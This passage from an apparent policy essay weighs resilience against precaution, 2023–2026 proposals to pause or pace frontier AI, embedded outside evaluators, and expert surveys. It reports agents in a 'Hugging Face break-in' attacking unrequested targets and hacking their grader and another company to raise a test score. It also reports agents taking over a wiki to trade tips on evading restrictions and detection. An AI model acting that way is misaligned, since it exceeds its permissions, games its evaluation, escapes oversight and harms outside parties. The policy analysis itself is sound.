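They now expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available. Their position has also shifted on recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates the research that produces better AI. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor thought that the field was nowhere close to it and that it would not lead to superintelligence in any case, though they admitted that their whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if someone achieved it. In 2026 measuring progress towards it is the first item on the STABL research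 agenda.

Kapoor and colleagues' remaining doubt is about the kind of work AI can do. They see rapid progress on tasks where a computer can check the answer, and a widening gap between those tasks and open-ended ones. In their first experiments, expert reviewers firmly rejected research papers by AI agents. This is good evidence that those agents could not replace a researcher from start to finish, but weaker evidence about the pace of AI research, because much of that work is writing code and running experiments whose results a computer can score.

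The restatement brings them closer to the supporters of continued development with safeguards. Both camps want testing, disclosure and protection for outside researchers, but they differ over how much a society should rely on controlling the model itself. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) interprets its survey of researchers as support for the normal-technology view.

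### The case against precaution as a rule

People who prefer resilience usually distrust the precautionary principle. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) makes the best-known objection to the strong form that participants at Wingspread adopted. He argues that it "leads in no direction at all". If people must avoid every risky step until someone has proved it safe, they must also avoid regulation and inaction, because those create risks too.

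A city that bans driverless cars until their makers prove them safe, for example, leaves the roads to human drivers, who kill people every day. If the city applied the same standard of proof to human driving, it would have to ban that too. Kapoor and colleagues describe driverless cars as safer than human drivers and cite resistance to them as an example of protecting the status quo for its own sake.

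Sunstein thinks the precautionary principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others. They feel losses more keenly than gains they never had, so a patient harmed by a faulty program counts for more than one a delayed program would have saved. They trust what is natural or familiar, fear risks that come easily to mind, and focus on how bad an outcome would be while neglecting how likely it is. They also overlook the side effects of regulation.

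A defender of Wingspread can reply that its rule is not paralysing in practice, because its burden of proof favours the status quo. This does not settle the disagreement, since Sunstein argues that the status quo has victims too. He still accepts that even a low risk can justify regulation, and in *Reconstructing the Precautionary Principle* (2012) he keeps a role for precaution against catastrophic and irreversible harms, with margins of safety for some lesser ones.

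Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, goes further and reverses the burden of proof. Marchant and Stevens (2017), in *Resilience*, quote his definition of permissionless innovation, under which people may experiment with new technologies and deal with any problems later, unless someone makes a compelling case that an invention will seriously harm society. Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, applied similar reasoning to AI in *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2019). They argued that precautionary rules would limit innovation and discourage adoption, harming economic growth, competitiveness and social progress.

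Those drawbacks are real, but listing them covers only one side of the comparison. Economists have tried to weigh both sides with models of delay. Thierer's rule also has a particular problem with opaque systems. If nobody can explain how a model works, a critic will struggle to make a compelling case that it is dangerous, and its developer will struggle to prove that it is safe. Under either rule, the side with the burden of proof will therefore often lose.

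### Proportion, and harm that cannot be undone

The philosopher Daniel Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015) avoids this problem by making proportionality part of the precautionary principle. A precaution must be consistent, meaning that the standard of evidence that justifies it must not also count against it. Among the precautions that pass this test, a regulator should prefer the less costly. Suppose that plausible evidence of serious harm is enough to justify action against medical AI. A complete ban fails the test if there is equally plausible evidence that it would lead to many patients' deaths. Limited release with close monitoring may pass, because it addresses the danger without creating a comparable one.

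Steel's reading removes the paralysis, but people still have to agree on which harms are plausible. In *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, the economist Kim Kaivanto (2025) makes the compatible argument that weak versions of the two principles do not contradict each other, since a regulator who follows either must also weigh the harm of wrongly blocking a useful technology.

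When nobody can estimate the probabilities at all, some writers turn to a rule called maximin. For each option *a*, look at the worst result it could have, and choose the option whose worst result is least bad:

choose *a* to maximise minₛ u(*a*, *s*),

where *s* ranges over the ways the world might turn out and u measures how good the result is. In *‘We simply do not know’* Sunstein takes an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. Option A brings either $100 or a bullet, option B either $50 or a slap on the wrist, and nobody knows the odds. Maximin selects B. Gardiner, following John Rawls, recommends the rule only where the probabilities are unknown, the chooser cares little about the gains given up, and the worst result is unacceptable. The threat must also be realistic.

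An article in *Lawfare*, a publication on law and national security, calls AI a prime example of a technology suited to such a strategy. Sunstein doubts that the second condition holds, because eliminating the worst cases from AI would also mean giving up extraordinary gains in health, safety and wealth. This objection is strong against a permanent ban on AI but much weaker against keeping one dangerous ability out of a public release, where people give up little and the worst case may be just as bad.

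The other reply to the resilience view is that resilience helps less when harm is irreversible or fast. Marchant and Stevens distinguish two parts of resilience, limiting the damage and recovering from it, and illustrate them with a storm that cuts off electricity. If 100,000 homes lose power for four days, the loss is 400,000 home-days. A power company that halves both the number of homes and the number of days reduces the loss to 100,000 home-days. When harm is irreversible, as death is, recovery is impossible and resilience can only limit the damage. If the harm is also fast, all the work of limiting it has to happen beforehand. People then need some idea of what will go wrong, so resilience loses its main advantage over prediction.

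Marchant and Stevens accept this. They say the case for regulating in advance is much stronger when risks are serious and irreversible, and they would apply the precautionary principle to experiments that make influenza viruses more contagious. They placed AI under resilience because in 2017 the danger of superintelligence seemed to them diffuse and distant. That division is now awkward, because an AI model that could guide an amateur through the influenza experiment would carry the risks of the virus.

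### Whether resilience works on systems that nobody can explain

In practice resilience is a collection of measures, and opacity affects them very differently.

**Backup procedures** require the least understanding of the AI system. *Into the next generation of digital protection AI resiliency* (2025) recommends standards for redundancy and recovery, defensive AI, and a kill switch under human control. If an opaque scheduling program crashes, a hospital can return to paper without knowing why. But a backup doesn't help if the program keeps running and nobody notices that it is wrong. The algorithm that ranked Black patients too low never crashed, so nobody had a reason to switch to a backup. Wiener made the same point about off switches. A backup also depends on people who still know how to do the work. Connected by Data's *AI and Resilience* (2024) argues that digital services are eroding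 the human contact people rely on when they are in trouble. It cites the Horizon scandal, in which the British Post Office prosecuted branch managers over shortfalls that existed only in faulty accounting software. Horizon was conventional software that engineers could in principle have explained.

**Liability** means that whoever causes harm pays for it. It doesn't require anyone to predict the harm, it compensates victims, and it gives companies a reason to be careful. Marchant and Stevens also point out that it fails when victims can't prove the cause or when the company is bankrupt by the time the harm appears. Opacity makes the cause harder to prove. A rejected job applicant who suspects a biased model has to connect the rejection to a fault that even the developer may be unable to locate. The European Commission proposed a directive in 2022 that would have let courts presume the causal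 link in some cases, but abandoned it in early 2025. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) finds that the law on compensation is especially undeveloped for AI harms that cross borders.

Ramakrishnan, in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, warns that the threat of lawsuits can also discourage developers from investigating and disclosing poorly understood risks, although society depends on them to do so. A company that studies its opaque model may produce evidence that is used against it in court. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) therefore combines liability with a duty to document safety practices throughout development and show them to an independent auditor. This seems the right fix, but it regulates developers before harm occurs.

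Sector regulators already have experience with systems of this kind. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (Selbst and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) points out that these regulators were applying existing rules to predictive software in employment, credit, housing and public benefits years before ChatGPT. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, prefers rules for specific applications to general ones (AEI, 2024). Regulators can often judge a system's results without an explanation of how it works, for example by comparing a lender's decisions across groups of applicants. But they need an explanation where the law gives people a right to reasons. American lenders must tell applicants specifically why they were refused credit, and a lender that cannot explain its model cannot honestly comply. General-purpose models raise another problem, because all the sectors share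 them and no single sector's regulator is responsible for them.

**Defensive security** is less hampered by opacity than any of these. When an AI system reports a flaw in a program, engineers can reproduce and repair it even if nobody knows how the system found it. Shortages of money and staff limit this defence. Kapoor and Narayanan name schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies among the places that lack protection, and a discovered flaw remains dangerous there until someone installs the repair.

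Reporting lets a regulator learn from harm and adjust. Marchant and Stevens recommend monitoring products after sale, reviewing rules at fixed intervals, and letting some rules expire unless the regulator renews them. People can report that a model gave a patient the wrong dose without explaining how the model works. But someone has to notice the harm first, which is hard for a patient whom an algorithm has left off a list for extra care, because the patient sees only that no invitation came.

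## The view that development should slow down or stop

Some experts doubt that any backup plan, lawsuit or incident report could contain the worst failures of a highly capable model, and they want more time before anyone builds such a model. Calls to slow down include at least four different demands, and people who accept one often reject another. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, supports the two mildest and opposes the rest.

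The mildest demand is for a way to slow AI development if the world later decides to do so. More than a thousand employees of AI companies called for this in a public statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) asked for slower progress immediately. *AI 2040*, a scenario by the nonprofit research group AI Futures Project, describes a slower route that reaches superintelligence around 2040. An open letter of March 2023 called for a temporary pause, and the Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe.

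| Demand | Who makes it | What it covers | What would start it | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build the means to slow down | Signers of *Pacing the Frontier* | Tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development | US support for an international effort | Nothing to end, because nobody has to slow down yet |
| Slow down now | Amodei; the AI Futures Project | Gains in the abilities of frontier models; training continues | Company promises, then agreements between companies and between governments | For Amodei, no fixed date; for the AI Futures Project, a target of about 2040 |
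| Pause for a time | Signers of the 2023 letter | Training of models more powerful than GPT-4 | A voluntary agreement or, failing that, a government order | The passing of at least six months |
| Ban until safety is shown | Signers of the Statement on Superintelligence | Superintelligence, but not other AI | A legal prohibition | Broad scientific agreement on safety, and strong public support |

Readers sometimes confuse calls to slow AI development with calls to pause it. Semafor described *AI 2040* as a call for a "temporary pause" in frontier research, although in the scenario research continues for years at a slower rate. The difference matters because a ban requires stronger justification. Someone can want the means to slow down without believing that a slowdown is necessary, but supporting a ban requires a strong reason to think that going ahead would be disastrous.

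### The pause letter of 2023

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published its letter on 22 March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signers asked all laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months and to use the time to write shared safety rules. If the companies did not agree quickly, they wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Most AI research would have continued under their proposal.

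Opacity was central to the letter's complaint that companies were racing to build "digital minds" that not even their creators could "understand, predict, or reliably control". In a sentence set in bold, the letter said that developers should build powerful systems "only once we are confident that their effects will be positive" and the risks manageable. That condition is much harder to meet than a six-month pause, which would end whether or not anyone had learned anything. Like the Wingspread rule, a requirement of confidence could hold up an unexplained model indefinitely. The letter made both demands, which may be why people who argued about it misunderstood each other.

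More than 50,000 people signed the letter within two months, but the number is a poor guide to how many wanted a pause. Struckman and Kupiec (2023), in *Why They're Worried*, asked some of the earliest signers for their reasons. They wrote to 143 people, received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 of the contributors. Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and a large majority did not expect the apocalyptic outcomes that parts of the letter described. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi signed even though he "disagreed with almost every line". These signers shared the belief that development was moving too fast. Some wanted to give companies an excuse to be careful, and others wanted to alert regulators or the public.

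Under the heading "The Root of the Problem", Struckman and Kupiec discuss bad engineering and the difficulty of interpreting models and aligning them (getting them to pursue the goals their makers intend). They treat misinformation, lost jobs and concentrated power as effects. They therefore seem to treat opacity more as a source of other harms than as a harm in itself. Their sample is small, and only about a quarter of those contacted responded, so it cannot show how the other signers ranked their worries.

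No leading laboratory announced a pause in response. Amodei still thinks the idea made little sense in 2023, because researchers would not have known what to do with the extra time. The models of that period could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argues that today's models do show the behaviour researchers need to understand.

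This is a fair objection to the letter's timing, but it applies to only one use of a pause. Governments could have spent six months writing rules and training inspectors, neither of which required better models to study.

### A ban with conditions for lifting it

The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The signers included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the political strategist Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. The ban would not cover most uses of AI, such as medical software and translation.

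Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute go further. They expect superintelligence built with anything like present methods to kill everyone, and they propose a treaty of unlimited duration. Even they seem to want superintelligence eventually, presumably after a very long delay. Under one design for such a treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that caps the computing power used in training, tracks AI chips and outlaws research leading towards superintelligence. People would keep the AI systems they already have.

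A ban of this kind avoids the main weakness of the 2023 letter because it ends when people have learned something, not on a set date. But nobody can test a superintelligence that does not exist, so scientists would have to reach their consensus by studying weaker systems and judging whether the results carry over. Opacity makes that judgement harder. If researchers cannot explain why a safety method works on one model, they have little reason to trust it on a much more capable one. The signers of the Statement on Superintelligence could reply that this is why the ban should stay in force. The statement also leaves open how many scientists could dissent without preventing a consensus.

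### The July 2026 statement from inside the companies

*Pacing the Frontier* is much more modest. Its website lists 1,171 signatories employed by frontier AI companies, including Amodei; Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI; Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta AI; and Anca Dragan, Google's vice-president for AI safety and alignment. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, also signed.

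The leading AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and the signers see a real risk that progress will then outpace people's ability to "understand or control the resulting systems". Society may need more time, but every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody has the tools to slow all frontier development. The signers therefore ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

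The signers did not ask anyone to slow down. Fortune (2026) called the wording careful and slightly vague, and suggested the political setting might explain it. The Trump administration had spent the previous two months restricting and selectively releasing frontier models under few clear rules. The vagueness also let people with different views sign. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, commented that the world must "coordinate to slow down the race". Schulman wrote only of a "possible need" for coordination, and wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved.

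Critics responded quickly. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists their complaints that the signers wanted rules favouring their own companies, were displaying their virtue, were naive about China, and were asking Washington to stop work that the industry could stop itself. The last complaint misreads the request, since one company's restraint does not create a way to check on the others. Inspection methods and legal powers also take time to build, so a government that waits until it is sure it needs them may be too late. They can be worth having even if nobody ever uses them.

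However, these tools would carry risks even while unused. A system that can monitor and limit every large training run gives whoever controls it a great deal of power, and the administration the signers turned to was already restricting models without much explanation. This is a reason to decide who will control the tools before their design is finished.

### A scenario for reaching superintelligence in 2040

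The AI Futures Project had published its own proposal earlier in July. The group, led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, became known for *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of where unchecked progress might lead. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that Vice-President JD Vance had read *AI 2027*. The group calls its new scenario "Plan A" because it is a recommendation, not a forecast. In it, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays it by ten years.

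The plan depends on a deal between the two countries that each can verify. They prohibit the very fast progress that could follow if AI systems took over AI research, so that abilities grow at closer to their historical rate. Data centres that train frontier models publish their research, including training methods and safety techniques, while those that serve customers stay private. The two governments also let several companies in several countries reach similar levels of ability. If the deal collapses, each side loses the computing power it has added since signing, for example through kill switches that its rival controls.

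These provisions answer an objection to most proposals for a slowdown, that a few companies or one government would end up in control of the technology. But they also make enforcement harder, because each additional company near the frontier could break the rules, and published research helps developers who cheat as much as those who comply. The plan relies on openness exposing more violations than it makes possible.

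A government could want the deal even if it thought disaster was only plausible. It would not have to believe that superintelligence will inevitably destroy humanity, a premise that accelerationists, who want AI to develop as fast as possible, dismiss. Kokotajlo told Semafor that his group are "not exactly de-growthers" and that people have to avoid the risks if they want to enjoy the abundance. Whether China would accept such a deal is a harder question.

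### Amodei's case for slowing down now

Amodei published his essay on 12 September 2026, in a week of public warnings from his own company. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reports that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Coxon had spent three years at the two companies working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. Evan Hubinger, a safety lead who stayed at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent.

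Nobody can check that figure against a record of past cases, and other well-informed people would give a very different one. The warnings are still informative because Hubinger gave his under his own name, even though his employer had a commercial interest in reassuring the public.

Amodei gives two reasons for his change of mind. One is recursive self-improvement, which he says has been drastically speeding up progress since about the summer. The other is the Hugging Face break-in, in which many copies of an OpenAI system worked together, attacking targets nobody had asked them to attack and trying to hack the program grading them. They did little damage, but Amodei thinks that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group with the same faults could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

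He defines pacing narrowly. Companies would go on training models, but they would take enough time to make each one safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. He proposes three measures, which need not happen strictly in order:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company gives a team of outsiders lasting access like that of an employee. The team checks whether the company keeps its safety promises, reports incidents and examines training as well as finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.
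- **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. According to Nolan, they would start where everyone's interests coincide, for example with a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

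Amodei thinks that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used it to advance alignment. He gives no calculation to support this.

Other people question Amodei's motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely, but points out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He objects to letting the industry police itself. One of Amodei's arguments gives Karpf's criticism some support. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", and if every company slows by the same amount, the leader keeps its lead.

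A self-interested person can still be right about the danger, so the objection bears mainly on who should write and enforce the rules. Amodei partly answered it in November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlined a law requiring risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and measures to pace the frontier. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes passages in which he says that American states should mostly be free to pass stricter laws, and that a company that obeys the new law should remain liable for harm it causes through carelessness. A company trying to capture its regulator would more likely want one federal law that overrode the states and shielded it from lawsuits.

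Anthropic tries to lead a "race to the top", in which its rivals copy its safety practices. Mowshowitz objects that it does this by staying near the front of the race to build superintelligence, which pushes the same rivals to go faster. If Anthropic's best practices are still inadequate, as he believes, that is a bad trade. Amodei concedes that being ahead "accelerates the field". But he repeats in the November essay that stopping or pausing would be infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states must not get there first, the benefits are great, and he believes that developers can build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed they could.

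### What the companies promised and what they delivered

Altman had already said on a podcast after the Hugging Face break-in that companies might "have to pace the rate of AI development" while society prepared, Axios reported. On the day Amodei's essay appeared, he agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development and promised that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators "employee-like access" (quoted in Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops AI, responded favourably too, according to Karpf.

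Later in September, OpenAI said it would let outside groups assess models during training, but it had named no partner and set no terms (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*). Altman then told the UN Security Council that no level of catastrophic risk from AI is acceptable and called for global standards (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*). At the end of the month, companies including Anthropic and OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement in which they pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

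Anthropic acted first, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access. The company was also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. It reasoned that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors, but that outsiders can examine this information and publish their conclusions.

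The first results came three weeks later and show both the value and the limits of the arrangement. Anthropic had assessed the danger that AI might automate its research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Nobody without inside access could have made that criticism with much authority.

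METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is more troubling because readers have to take much of its reasoning on trust. Nolan had reported in September that evaluators would publish without Anthropic's editorial control. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely and list what was missing, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR adds that much of the removed evidence has several plausible interpretations.

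OpenAI's programme began on 16 November and is narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four partners. Six people from Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, will work inside the company for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says they will look for signs that models try to subvert human control and check whether anyone would detect the reasoning behind it. METR will examine bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal tests for faults such as deception. The fourth partner, Goodfire, will apply interpretability methods to models in training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

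Several safety researchers said that this was not what Altman had promised. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that the assessors cannot read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must inform the company before any substantial conversation. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) adds that Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

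OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards for such programmes exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of partners but insists that the pledge remains unmet. He seems right on both points. The assessors will see far more than outsiders normally do, but an inspector who needs the company's help to find a critical employee is badly placed to discover what the company has overlooked or would prefer to hide.

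None of this has slowed development yet. Evaluators can report how fast a company is moving, but they cannot make it slow down, and there is no agreed limit on the pace of development for them to enforce.

### The argument behind the demands

The documents differ in tone and in what they ask for, but most of them rely on the same argument:

1. The abilities of frontier models are growing faster than people's capacity to understand and control them.
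2. Some mistakes with such models would be catastrophic, and nobody could undo them.
3. Competition prevents any single company or country from slowing down alone.
4. Therefore companies and governments should act together to slow development, or at least make themselves able to.

The incidents of 2026 support the premise that AI capability is growing faster than understanding, because agents could do things their makers did not yet know how to prevent. The agents behind the Hugging Face break-in also hacked at least one other company, Modal Labs, and Axios reported that they did it to get a better score on the test. Nolan also describes an earlier case in which OpenAI's agents took over a German programming wiki, made more than 15,000 edits and used it to exchange tips on avoiding restrictions and detection.

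But the premise compares two rates of growth that have no common unit of measurement. Understanding is growing too, and Amodei himself calls current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into what can go wrong. METR also found that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, so the premise concerns the trend more than the present danger. The strongest evidence for that trend would be proof that AI is now speeding up its own development, but much of what METR saw about this is secret.

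Some mistakes with AI may be irreversible. With ordinary software, engineers release a product, see what breaks and repair it. Benjamin Rosman, one of the signers whom Struckman and Kupiec interviewed, feared a future in which "you only have one shot" at getting AI right. There would be no second chance after human extinction, and there might be none if people could no longer switch a system off.

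The examples that advocates describe are milder. Amodei's botnet would be enormously expensive, but the world has recovered from losses of hundreds of billions of dollars. The Hugging Face break-in was reversible and led OpenAI to tighten its practice, so an optimist could cite it as evidence that companies learn from small failures before large ones arrive. The optimist would have to assume that failures will come in order of size, which they may not if abilities jump between one model and the next. This premise is therefore much better supported as a claim about what could happen than about what is likely, and people who put the probability near zero have little reason to accept even a short pause.

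**Can one company slow down alone?** It can, at least for a while. OpenAI suspended some training after the break-in, and Anthropic opened itself to evaluators before anyone required it. But a company can't easily stay slow for years while its rivals catch up, and if they do catch up, its restraint will hardly have slowed progress at the frontier.

The usual model of this is the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that two companies each choose whether to race or to slow down. If both slow down, each gets a payoff of 3, and if both race, each gets 1. A company that races while the other slows gets 4 and leaves its rival with 0. Racing pays better whatever the rival does (4 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), so both companies race and get 1, although both would prefer 3. An agreement can change this if cheating is costly. If inspectors catch a cheat with probability d and the penalty is F, a company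 whose rival keeps the agreement does better to keep it too when

4 − dF < 3, that is, when dF > 1.

Embedded evaluators increase the chance of detecting a violation, which is why Amodei regards them as the key to verifying any agreement. They don't increase the penalty for a violation, and so far no company faces one for going too fast.

These numbers may overstate the dilemma. If executives believe that a reckless race could end in disaster for them as well, racing alone may be worth only 2 to them, less than the 3 they get from slowing down together. Each company would then slow down without being threatened, provided it had good evidence that the others were slowing down too. One leading company, quoted in Lawfare, says it expects that it would "slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same.

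Competition law complicates any such bargain. When rivals agree to produce less, their customers usually suffer, and American antitrust law exists partly to prevent such agreements. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that fear of antitrust action may deter companies even from demonstrably beneficial cooperation. The earlier proposal *Coordinated Pausing* describes four ways to organise a pause when tests reveal a dangerous ability. Companies could pause in response to public pressure, agree among themselves to pause, or accept a shared auditor whose findings would bind them all, or the law could require every developer to run the tests and pause if a model fails.

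A legal duty looks the most defensible of these arrangements. A private agreement would let the largest companies decide how fast their whole industry moves, and outsiders would struggle to tell a safety pause from a cartel. A law would give officials power they might abuse, but voters and courts have some control over them.

### Executives who reject a slowdown

Some business leaders reject the argument. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told reporters in June 2025 that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said about AI. He said Amodei considered the technology so frightening that only Anthropic should build it, and argued that the safe way to develop it was in the open. Anthropic denied that Amodei had ever claimed this. Nvidia sells the chips that frontier companies train on, so Huang has at least as much money at stake as the people he criticises. His point about openness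 is still a good argument against letting a few companies certify one another, and the AI Futures Project reached a similar conclusion from the opposite starting point.

The investor Marc Andreessen made a moral case against delay in a 2023 manifesto, writing that any slowing of AI will cause deaths, and that deaths a suppressed technology would have prevented are a form of murder. Amodei also takes this concern seriously. He opens his argument for slowing down by saying that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

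The three premises above cannot settle this disagreement, because they leave out the cost of waiting. A rough calculation shows what is missing. Suppose that advanced AI would save 10 million lives a year, so that a two-year delay costs 20 million. In a world of 8 billion people, the delay saves as many lives as it costs if it lowers the chance of human extinction by

20 million ÷ 8 billion = 0.25 percentage points.

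Someone who shares Hubinger's estimate that the risk is more than 10 per cent can easily believe that two careful years could achieve this, but someone who puts the whole risk at one in a thousand cannot, because a delay can't remove more risk than there is. The case for delay would be stronger if future generations were counted, and weaker if the count included the chance that delay might merely change who builds the technology.

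## What surveys of experts show about pace, risk and opacity

The case for delay depends heavily on how likely a catastrophe is, and Hubinger's figure of more than 10 per cent is one person's estimate. Surveys of people who study or build AI show how widely such estimates vary, how fast respondents would like progress to be, and whether they expect anyone to be able to explain the systems. Most of the answers are more than a year old, and the wording of the questions strongly affects them.

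The two largest surveys reached thousands of researchers. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, the research group AI Impacts surveyed people who had recently published in six leading AI conferences and journals. O'Donovan and colleagues, at University College London (UCL), surveyed researchers who had posted AI papers on a preprint server. They also summarise three other surveys, by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, a professional society), the Pew Research Center, and Luye Bao and colleagues.

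Two smaller studies examine people's reasons in more depth. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 specialists about their beliefs ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe). Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers at length. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, asked 350 experts about politics and power. Several of these surveys include questions about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for AI that matches or exceeds people at most kinds of intellectual work.

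| Survey | Who answered | Number (response rate) | Date | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | Authors in six leading AI venues | 2,778 (about 15%) | October 2023 | Which rate of progress would make you "most optimistic for humanity's future"? | 35% slower, 27% current speed, 39% faster |
| AI Impacts | As above | As above | As above | Will users in 2028 be able to know "the true reasons" for an AI system's choice? | 61% unlikely, 20% even odds, 20% likely |
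| AI Impacts | As above | As above | As above | How much should society prioritise AI safety research, compared with now? | 70% more |
| UCL | Authors of AI preprints | 4,260 (7.6%) | June–July 2024 | How do AI's risks and benefits compare? | 87% benefits outweigh or balance risks, 9% risks outweigh benefits |
| UCL | As above | As above | As above | "What one thing most worries you about AI?" | 3.4% existential risk, 3.8% the "black box" |
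| AAAI | Members of the society | 475 | Published 2025 | Which matters more, an "acceptable risk-benefit profile" or pursuing AGI directly? | 77% risk-benefit profile, 23% AGI |
| Pew | AI experts | 1,013 | Published April 2025 | Questions on AI's effects and its regulation | Experts more optimistic than the public; both want more regulation |
| Bao and colleagues | AI scientists | 2,352 (8%) | Published October 2025 | Ratings of AI's risks and benefits | 41% rate both as high, 21% are mainly positive |
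| Field | AI researchers, engineers and safety specialists | 111 (about 10%) | Published early 2025 | When should "we" build AGI? | 23% as fast as possible, 28% soon, 42% eventually but not soon, 7% never |
| Field and colleagues | Researchers, mostly at frontier companies and universities | 25 (14%) | August–September 2025 | Interviews on AI that automates AI research | 20 of 25 call it one of the most severe and urgent risks |
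| CFR | Experts on AI's future | 350 | Published 2026 | How concentrated will frontier AI be in 2035? | 46% in a few hands, 54% spread among dozens of actors |

### How fast researchers want progress to be

AI Impacts asked the most direct question about pace. Grace and colleagues asked researchers what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, and told them to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally. This assumption rules out rivals who refuse to slow down, so the answers show what pace researchers would like, but little about whether they think a slowdown is achievable.

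Opinion was close to evenly divided. Somewhat slower progress was the most popular choice, at 30 per cent, while 23 per cent wanted somewhat faster progress, 16 per cent much faster and 5 per cent much slower. Four in five chose either the current speed or a modest change from it, so the survey offers little support for a halt, and not much more for going as fast as possible. The question did not include an option to stop altogether.

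"Current speed" also meant the speed in 2023. If progress has accelerated since then, as Amodei and others at the frontier companies report, a researcher who was content with the old pace may now want a slowdown. About 62 per cent preferred progress no faster than in 2023, counting the 27 per cent who chose the current speed and the 35 per cent who wanted slower progress. But some of the 27 per cent may have taken the current speed to include its upward trend, so the figure is only a rough guide to what respondents would say today.

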